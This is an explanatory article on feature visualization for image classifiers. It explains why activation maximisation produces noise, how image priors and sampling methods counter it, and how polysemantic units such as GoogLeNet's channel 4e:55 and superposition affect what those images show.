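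Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found evidence for the first cause without using gradients. They mutated images at random and kept those that raised a class's probability. On a digit classifier, images that looked like static reached 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. On AlexNet, mutating separate pixels was much less effective. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. When they evolved regular images, with symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. These images were also mostly unrecognisable, though many contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing the static therefore does not guarantee an image that a person would label as the network does.

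The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's label. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after such a change. Nearly the same algorithm produces both kinds of image, and the main difference is whether it starts from a photograph or from noise. A linear unit shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image, with the signs alternating from pixel to pixel. Raising or lowering every number by one grey level out of 255, according to the sign of its weight, adds about 1,505 to the activation. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 adds at most 2.55. In a smooth photograph, neighbouring pixels are almost equal,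 so the positive and negative weights cancel and the activation stays near zero. The input that activates the unit most is a fine alternating pattern, which training images rarely contain.

If this sensitivity causes the noise, removing it should clean up the images. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran what amounts to a test of this. They trained one ResNet-50 in the usual way and another on the worst small change $\delta$ to each training image:

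$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

They then maximised units in the layer before the logits, with no image prior. The ordinary network's images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. The robust network's images showed recognisable features, which stayed the same across different starting images and also appeared in the real images that excited the unit most. This is strong evidence for the link, but it does not make the ordinary network's images any more readable, because the robust network has learned different features.

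The second cause is in the backward pass. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace part of the noise to convolutions with a stride. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter of width 3 that moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. On the way back, each pixel receives a contribution from every filter position that covered it, and the number of contributions is

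$$1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1 .$$

In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels get four contributions while their neighbours get two or one. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, whatever the image contains. A filter whose width is a multiple of the stride avoids the uneven counts, but its learned weights can still produce a similar pattern.

Max-pooling adds less regular noise. During backpropagation, it sends the whole gradient to the cell that held the maximum, as in the deconvnet, whereas average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the share of high frequencies in a ResNet-50's gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the cause is the network's design rather than what it has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling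 reduced the high frequencies.

Activation maximisation adds up hundreds of gradients, so a checkerboard that would do little harm in one gradient builds up because it falls on the same pixels every time. Odena and colleagues found severe artefacts when DeepDream kept the image in a fixed position and milder ones when it shifted the image at each step. However, the robust ResNet-50 gave clean images without shifting, so stride and pooling cannot be the whole explanation. *Feature Visualization* states that nobody fully understands the patterns. Researchers suppress them with image priors and random transformations.

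### What a maximum leaves out

Even a perfectly clean synthesised image would show only what raises a unit's activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that respond to the absence of a concept. It defines a unit as encoding a concept's absence if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

A unit that responds to the absence of a concept is easy to build. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and another, positive input to keep it active when the concept is missing. In one experiment, a two-layer convolutional network learned to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The patches that excited this output most were red and blue. Someone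 looking at them would conclude that the output detects those colours, and would not learn that it depends on the absence of green, because the best patch lacks green but so do countless others.

Their remedy is to minimise the activation as well. For a linear unit this adds nothing, because the minimum is just the maximum with its signs reversed. For the weights $(3,4,0)$, the minimum is $(-0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$. For a unit behind a layer of ReLUs, the maximising and minimising images can show unrelated things, since one set of lower units raises the activation and another set lowers it. In the example, the minimum is a patch of green. The program has to minimise the input to the unit's own ReLU, because the output is zero however strongly an image inhibits the unit. Olah and his co-authors had already produced minimising images in 2017, but to see more of a unit's range, not as evidence about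 absent concepts.

To find out whether ImageNet networks contain such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most excited each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner. The average activations were:

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
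| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches are an important control because pasting anything into a photograph makes it unnatural. They account for only a small part of the drop. The inhibition is real and large on average, but what the inhibiting patches depict is less certain, because people have to judge that by eye. In the examples the paper shows, a channel important for one class responded to that class's features and was inhibited by those of a similar class. One was excited by Border Collies and inhibited by Leonbergers, another large, long-haired breed. The features of the wrong breed help to tell similar breeds apart, but a maximising image would leave them out.

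Overlooking how a network uses a feature's absence can also leave a shortcut in place. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A common correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". With that correction, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising both uses raised the figure to 43%. On photographs without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without patches.

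## Keeping the synthetic image natural, and what that adds

To keep activation maximisation from ending in noise, a program can subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images and maximise $h(x)-\lambda R(x)$. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* fits nearly all such methods into a single update rule, which in simplified form is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}+\epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

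Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images. The first step raises the activation, and the second makes the image more natural. Nobody can write down $p$, so the methods use different substitutes for it. Using a penalty amounts to assuming that $p(x)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$, so even the simplest penalty contains an assumption about what images look like.

### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

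The effect of total variation, Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, depends on the exponent $\beta$, as three rows of six pixels show:

| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth ramp: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both versions discourage the alternating pattern. With $\beta=2$, however, a sharp edge receives five times the penalty of a ramp, so the program tends to turn edges into ramps.

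Blurring the image slightly before each step has a similar effect. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the alternating row turns into an even grey of 0.5 (except at the ends) in one step. The sharp edge becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 and softens further at every step unless the gradient restores it. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to penalising each frequency in the image, with higher frequencies penalised more. Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but largely preserves its edges, reduces this loss.

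Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount $\tau$, so that it maximises an average:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(\tau(x))\big].$$

The linear unit with alternating weights in the previous section shows why this helps. An alternating pattern activates it most, but shifting that pattern by one pixel reverses the sign of the activation, so the average over many random shifts is close to zero. A broad shape changes little when it moves by a pixel, so its average activation stays high. To make most of its images, *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it again by up to eight pixels and cropped off the padding.

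All these rules act on small neighbourhoods, so an image made for the "bell pepper" logit may still contain several pieces of pepper but no whole one. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may be easier for a search that changes individual pixels to add more skin than to form a whole pepper.

### A different path to the same maxima

An image can also be written as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own frequency and direction. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ computes the strength and position of each pattern, and its inverse rebuilds the image. In natural images, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises a set of rescaled coefficients $z$ instead of pixels:

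$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z),$$

where $w$ is large for low frequencies and small for high ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scaling gives all frequencies equal energy in $z$ for a typical photograph. A similar change of coordinates removes the correlation between the red, green and blue values, which the program measures on the training set.

Every image still corresponds to exactly one $z$, so the best image in the old coordinates is also the best in the new ones. The new coordinates change how fast the search moves in each direction. Suppose the activation is highest when a coarse and a fine pattern are both at full strength, and each ordinary step closes a tenth of the remaining gap for both. After 20 steps, both are at 88%. If the coarse pattern instead has $w=1$ and the fine one $w=0.1$, the fine pattern moves only $0.1^2$ times as fast, because $w$ enters once in the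 gradient and once in the conversion back to an image. After 20 steps, the coarse pattern is again at 88%, but the fine one is at 2%. After 2,560 steps, the number used in *Feature Visualization*, the fine pattern is at 92%.

In this example, the method removes noise only if the search stops early. A real network has many local maxima, and the new coordinates can also change which one the search reaches. Olah and his co-authors could not tell how much of the improvement came from each effect. Their searches had not finished, which suggests that the speed of the search mattered, but the change of coordinates also reduced high frequencies when they switched off every other constraint.

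### Fixing the magnitudes

The Fourier method worked on GoogLeNet and VGG but produced unreadable images for deeper networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs did, whereas images from older networks such as VGG did not. They argue that scaling down the high frequencies is not enough in a very deep network, where these frequencies eventually appear in the image anyway. Adding more random transformations didn't solve the problem.

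Their method, MACO, doesn't let the high frequencies grow at all. A Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of a striped pattern, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its stripes fall. Experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[h\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big],$$

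where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of photographs such as ImageNet. To implement it:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the photographs and average the magnitudes at each frequency. This gives $r$, which can be stored and reused for every unit.
2. Choose starting phases, for instance at random.
3. Combine $r$ with the phases and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
4. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Cut out a random crop, whose relative size comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and spread 0.1, and resize it.
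5. Compute the activation, and backpropagate through the crop and the inverse transform to the phases.
6. Update the phases and return to step 3. Fel and colleagues took 256 steps with the NAdam optimiser and a learning rate of 1.0.

The backward pass also produces a gradient for each pixel. Averaging these gradients over all steps gives a transparency mask that hides the parts of the image the search hardly changed.

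In a test on 500 class images from a ResNet, six other classifiers assigned between 82% and 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. MACO improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) only slightly, from 318 to 313. FID compares the features of synthetic and real images, and is lower when they are more alike.

Removing the crops and the noise from MACO raised the average logit on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, from 5.1 to 11.7, but made the images less natural, with the FID worsening from 208 to 325. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the logit. They also note that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show a spurious feature. For example, if a unit responds to an unusually fine texture, MACO cannot give that texture more energy than an average photograph has at those frequencies.

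A later application shows that the problem with transformers is only partly solved. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualise the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the network gave the resulting image the same label. The labels matched for 92% of images with a ResNet-50 but only 11% with a vision transformer. When they maximised features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own units, the figure rose to 99%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the choice of unit rather than the image prior.

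### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The references for a class are random training photographs of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the image patches that activate it most.

The program compares distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0, 9 and 2 at four positions of the synthetic image, and 1, 7, 3 and 0 in the reference. Each synthetic value gets the reference value of the same rank as its target, so the targets are 3, 0, 7 and 1, and the average squared difference is 2.25. Gradient descent on the image reduces this number. Because sorting discards position, the program doesn't copy the layout of the photograph. An image full of repeated eyes would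 have too many high activations in a channel that responds to eyes, so the method discourages repetition unless the photographs have it too.

Reference patches for a unit that responds to beaks may all contain grass. To keep the grass out of the synthetic image, the program multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. It computes this estimate with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method normally used for heat maps. The program also adds the usual penalties on total variation and extreme pixel values.

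Görgün and colleagues tested the class images on the network they came from and on CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. The results for a ResNet-50 were:

| Images | Same network recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – |

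MACO's scores here are hard to reconcile with those Fel and colleagues reported. The two teams used different ResNets and image sizes, and such scores seem to depend heavily on the settings. VITAL's advantage is very large, but part of it follows from the design, because VITAL acknowledges that FID measures something close to what the method optimises. A high CLIP score shows that an image is recognisable, but not what the logit depends on. Photographs of dumbbells often include arms, so an image that matches their statistics may include arms even if they don't affect the logit. The relevance weights are meant to prevent this, so the result is only as reliable as the relevance estimates.

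### Learned generators

A stronger prior comes from a second network that has learned to draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had three goals. Given the activations of a photograph in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the generator had to produce an image that was close to the photograph, had similar activations, and looked real enough to fool a third network trained to spot fakes. To visualise a unit, the program keeps both networks fixed and searches for a code $y$:

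$$y^*=\arg\max_{y}\ h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert.$$

The gradient passes from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. Nguyen and his co-authors set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs.

The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones and often showed whole objects. Generators that worked from convolutional activations produced repeated fragments, probably because each activation controls only a small area of the image. The team found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. They chose the step size, penalty and number of steps that gave the best-looking pictures, so their judgement of what looks natural was also part of the prior.

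Since then, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, have largely replaced this kind of generator. *DEXTER* (2025) controls one by searching for a text prompt whose images activate the unit. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) changes the code of an existing photograph so that a diffusion model redraws it with more or less of what activates a target. For a brain area that responds to faces, its images were more realistic than those of an earlier diffusion method (an FID of 154 against 256), but they raised the predicted activation less (by 0.89 against 0.98).

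### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for a single best image is a mistake. Even with a perfect model of natural images, the most probable image can be unlike any typical one. One example is images of pure noise whose 150,528 numbers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is blank, with a length of 0, but practically every sample has a length close to 388, the square root of 150,528.

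They look for a distribution $q$ instead. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a level $m$, they choose the one closest to natural images $p$. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$ over images drawn from $q$. The solution is

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta h(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ increases with $m$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the exponent in total variation.) Four kinds of image, with made-up numbers, show how it works:

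| Kind of image | Natural probability | Activation | Share when β = 1 | Share when β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most photographs | 0.90 | 0 | 42.6% | about 0% |
| Weakly activating photographs | 0.09 | 2 | 31.5% | about 0% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 0.01 | 4 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| Noise that excites the unit | 10⁻²⁰ | 20 | about 0% | 99.9% |

With $\beta=1$, strongly activating photographs are 26 times as common as in nature, and there is still practically no noise. With $\beta=3$, almost every sample is noise. By comparison, if we searched a dataset for activations of at least 2, nine out of ten results would be weakly activating photographs.

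Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as $p$ to draw samples. At each step from noise to image, the program estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the activation for that estimate, and moves the picture slightly along it. They tested the method on a large convolutional network from the DINOv3 family, using 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. At similar activations (16.2 for their method and 16.5 for MACO), their samples scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's. They also criticise text-guided methods such as *DEXTER*, because a prompt can describe only features that can be put into words.

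The method makes the trade-off explicit through $\beta$, which sets how far the samples may depart from natural images, but doesn't remove it. The diffusion model only approximates $p$, and the paper concedes that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural. Sampling is also slower and needs more memory than optimisation.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior

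The image may be one that the network would never receive in use if the prior is weak. Strengthening the prior makes the image look familiar, but some of its content may then come from the prior and not from the unit.

To test whether their generator could draw things absent from its training data, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. For one network the altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged, for another their colours were swapped, and for the third they were blurred. The same generator produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects for the altered classes and mostly normal ones for the rest. It can therefore draw unfamiliar things when they activate the unit being visualised.

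This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, although it rests on looking at the pictures. It is weaker evidence about what else appears in the scene. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if an image made for the "lawn mower" logit contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which mowers stand on lawns, so it may add grass to any mower. Image quality also dropped on GoogLeNet and fell further on a ResNet, whose designs differ more from AlexNet's. Differences between networks' images could therefore reflect how well each network suits the generator.

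A more direct test is to change the prior and keep the unit. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this with neurons in macaque visual cortex. They used the firing rate to guide two generators at once. One was the type that Nguyen's team had used, which tends to produce textures, and the other was BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. For one recording site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird on grass, with a similar curve in the bird's neck. The site responded about equally to both images. A bird was evidently not necessary for the response, but someone who saw only BigGAN's image could easily have thought it was.

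Across all sites, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than pairs from different sites (an average similarity of 0.414 against 0.397). Units in convolutional networks also produced pairs that were more alike than expected by chance. These units reached higher activations with the texture generator in every layer tested, including the one that classifies objects, so realistic objects did not activate them most strongly.

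A photographic prior can't help with brain scans. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) trained small networks to detect artificial lesions in slices of MRI scans, then visualised their features using only penalties and random transformations. A network trained on square lesions produced sharp rectangles, and one trained on blurred round lesions produced soft, round patterns. Since the visualisations used the same kind of constraints, the shapes must have come from the networks. A third network identified a person's sex from a scan with 92% accuracy, but its images remained ambiguous. Weak priors can recover a simple shape that the researcher already knows, but they have been less useful where nobody knows what to expect. One edge-preserving filter also did not transfer well to the scans and smoothed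 them too much, possibly because of their dark background.

Without a learned prior, the search can also produce a much higher response than a real image does. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a Fourier parameterisation and a mild penalty to maximise the response of the brain's face area, as predicted by a network trained on brain recordings. All five runs produced parts of faces, such as eyes and noses, which cannot have come from a learned prior. The predicted response was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. The comparison uses only one photograph, so another real face might do as well. In colour, the program reached almost the same value but covered the face with fine pink and teal texture. Bladon and Bent attribute part of the activation to this texture.

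A predicted response of this size could be a quirk of the network that makes the prediction. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested similar images, also made without a generative model, against measured human brain activity. The images reliably activated the brain regions they were made for, so an image that looks unlike any photograph can still contain features that a real visual system responds to.

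## Whether a unit has one meaning

Images that strongly activate a unit, whether real or synthetic, explain it only if the unit has roughly one function. The best-known unit that seems to have several is channel 55 in GoogLeNet's "mixed4e" layer (4e:55). In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented it as a strange mixture because the images synthesised for it showed cats and foxes but also cars. Olah and his co-authors took this as a sign that single units may not be the right things to study.

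In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others studied the unit again. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), they found that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual feature, but rejected this because the synthesised images contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. In October 2026 Cammarata changed his mind and said that cats and cars did share such a feature.

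If a unit responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, someone who sees only a synthesised image of a cat will wrongly expect a car not to activate it. If the unit responds to something that cats and cars share, the image also misleads, because it includes whiskers and fur that may not affect the unit's response.

### Facets, directions and superposition

A facet is one of several visually different kinds of input that activate the same unit. For example, the logit for "grocery store" should rise for both a shopfront and shelves of vegetables, because both belong to one concept. A unit is polysemantic if its facets appear unrelated. This judgement depends on the observer, since one person may see a connection that another misses.

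A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If the vector $a$ holds the activations of all channels at one position, the activation of a direction $d$ is $d\cdot a$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The superposition hypothesis is that units look polysemantic because a network has more features than a layer has units, and therefore stores them along overlapping directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. If a layer has more features than units, some units must respond to several features, but this can also happen in a layer with enough units for each feature to have its own.

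Suppose a layer has two units and only two features to store. Before the ReLU, a cat produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) and a car produces (−0.6, 0.8). The second unit responds to both, so it looks polysemantic, even though the two features don't interfere. Projecting the activations onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 1 for the cat and 0 for the car. The features are only rotated relative to the units, so anyone who found the two directions could read both features perfectly.

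In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units. *God Help Us* gives an example with five concepts in two units. The five directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only "dog" is present, its own direction has an activation of 1, its two neighbours have 0.31 and the other two have −0.81. In a later unit, a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU can remove everything except "dog".

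This works as long as the concepts, such as cats and cars, rarely appear in the same place. If "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart" on the pentagon, the activations for a picture containing both a dog and a heart add up to a vector that points towards "apple". The readings are 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart", so only "apple" remains active after the bias and the ReLU. Representing the concepts with fewer units therefore causes occasional errors.

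The 2020 paper gave a second example in which this seemed to happen. GoogLeNet has a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several units that mainly detected dogs, instead of going to another unit that detected only cars. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues suggested that sharing units in this way let the network use fewer of them, and that later layers could recover the car signal from the units' combined activity.

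### Making a unit show its facets

Ordinary activation maximisation tends to return one facet, or a blend of several. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed a remedy in 2016, multifaceted feature visualisation, which uses photographs to choose different starting points:

1. Collect the photographs that belong to a class, or those that strongly activate a hidden unit.
2. Record the network's activations on each photograph in a late, fully connected layer.
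3. Compress these activations to two dimensions and sort the photographs into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
5. Start activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

For the "grocery store" logit, the search might start from a blurred shopfront for one cluster and from blurred shelves for another. The starting image supplies the overall layout and colours, so the results look more coherent than those that start from noise, but some of their layout comes from the photographs. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and a unit with a single facet would still get ten starting images, so differences between the results need not correspond to separate facets.

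*Feature Visualization* used a different method, which needs no photographs. It synthesises several images at once and adds a reward for making them differ, the diversity term. To compare two images, the program first describes each by how often pairs of channels are active together:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}a_{pi}\,a_{pj},$$

where $a_{pi}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The entry for "eye" and "fur" is large if eyes and fur occur in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. Moving an eye from left to right therefore doesn't count as a difference. The program then maximises

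$$\sum_{m}h(x_m)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{m\neq n}\frac{G^{(m)}\cdot G^{(n)}}{\lVert G^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert G^{(n)}\rVert},$$

in which the first sum rewards images that excite the unit and the second penalises pairs with similar descriptions.

This term produced the images of cars for 4e:55 and the images without eyes for the dog-fur channel discussed earlier. But it rewards difference whether or not the unit has several facets. *Feature Visualization* warned that it could add unnecessary details to make the images differ. For 4e:55, the cars can be checked against real photographs, and the unit's dataset examples include cars as well.

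Neither method can show whether a unit's facets are related. Both can produce images of a cat, a fox and a car for the same unit, but a person has to judge whether these represent one concept or three.

### Are units better than other directions?

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes this judgement away from the person looking at the pictures. It compares each unit with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People had already outlined these concepts in some 63,000 images. The procedure is:

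1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that channel $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's feature map to the size of each image and mark the area above the threshold. Call this mask $M_k(x)$.
3. Compare the mask with the area that people outlined for a concept $c$, written $L_c(x)$, over the whole dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

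4. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

If a channel's masks cover 100 pixels, the outlines of cats cover 150 and the two overlap in 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The threshold is only 0.04. If the masks and outlines cover 1,000 pixels each, an overlap of 77 is enough to reach it, so a channel can count as a cat detector even though more than nine-tenths of its strongest activity falls on other things. The label gives the best match on the list, which does not establish that the channel has a single meaning.

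Bau and colleagues used this score to test whether units are just one arbitrary set of axes. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, a rotation of the original axes. A rotation loses no information, so a linear classifier trained on the rotated activations could do exactly as well as before. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. It should have stayed about the same if the original axes were arbitrary.

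This is good evidence that training aligns features with units more than chance would, probably because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the network's own axes a special role. *Feature Visualization* found the same tendency by eye, but less clearly, since many random directions also gave readable pictures. The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might still do better than units.

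The method also depends on its list of concepts, which includes cats and cars but no simple outlines such as wedges. A unit that responded to wedges would get the label of whichever object most often contains one, or no label.

### Looking at combinations of units

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a method for visualising combinations of units that occur in practice. The method records the activations of all channels in a layer at one position in each of hundreds of thousands of photographs. It arranges these vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, then divides the map into a grid and averages the vectors in each cell. It then synthesises an image for each average by activation maximisation in the direction of that vector.

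An atlas maps activations across all 832 channels of the layer that contains 4e:55. A cat's face and the front of a car may produce the same activation in channel 55, but they differ in many of the other channels, so the network can distinguish them even if this unit can't, and they would land in different parts of the map. This makes an atlas useful for studying how the network separates two classes, such as frying pans and woks, but less useful for deciding what a particular unit does. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two also moves some vectors away from their true neighbours, and the average of the vectors in a cell may be a combination that no photograph produced.

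A sparse autoencoder tries to find a better set of directions. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activations $a$, rewrites them as a longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the original activations from that list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W(a-b)+c),\qquad \hat a=Df+b.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j .$$

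The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second pushes most features to zero, so that a few active features have to describe each input. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer, and its length is fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink $f$ and enlarge $D$ to compensate. If the pentagon described the activations correctly, a well-trained autoencoder with five features should recover its five directions, even though the layer has only two units.

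*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers, which contain units that each respond to curves of one orientation. *Curve Detectors* reports that these units together cover every orientation, but the autoencoders revealed more curve features that filled gaps between the units. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into parts that were easier to interpret.

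The missing curves are evidence that even a well-behaved layer contains features that no single unit represents. They are weaker evidence that the network uses the same units to represent unrelated features. A curve whose orientation lies between those of two units will excite both a little, and an autoencoder can give that combination its own feature, even though the curves involved are all related.

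Splitting a unit into features with an autoencoder is similarly ambiguous. Even if 4e:55 responds to a single shape, cats and cars with that shape will activate different sets of other units, so an autoencoder may reach a lower training loss by using two features. It would then separate "cat" from "car" even though the unit was not a mixture. Autoencoders trained from different random starts can also learn partly different features, which makes it harder to treat any one list of features as the network's own.

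The extra directions can still be useful when single units are hard to interpret, as Yamauchi and colleagues found for a vision transformer. But their test measures whether a feature supports the prediction, and a feature can do that without having a meaning that a person could name.

### Labels in words

A network has thousands of units, and an autoencoder can have many times more features, so researchers increasingly use programs to label them. *CLIP-Dissect* does this without outlines drawn by people. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each photograph in a large set. It then compares a unit's activations across the photographs with each word's scores, and labels the unit with the word whose scores match most closely. *DEXTER* searches for a text prompt instead, and newer systems use language-model agents that propose a description, test it on further inputs and revise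 it.

A word list, like the concepts in Network Dissection, limits the descriptions a unit can receive. A program that can choose only "cat", "fox" or "car" will label 4e:55 a mixture even if the unit responds to a single feature that isn't on the list. A better test of a description is whether it predicts the unit's activation on new photographs. If 4e:55 detects "cat faces and car fronts", it should respond to a round-faced cat but not to the corner of a table, whereas "pointed shapes" predicts the opposite.

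### The V shape

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his new reading in an essay on 15 October 2026. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he describes opening the grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing they might show. His answer was that 4e:55 is "not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

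Other images fit the same pattern. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

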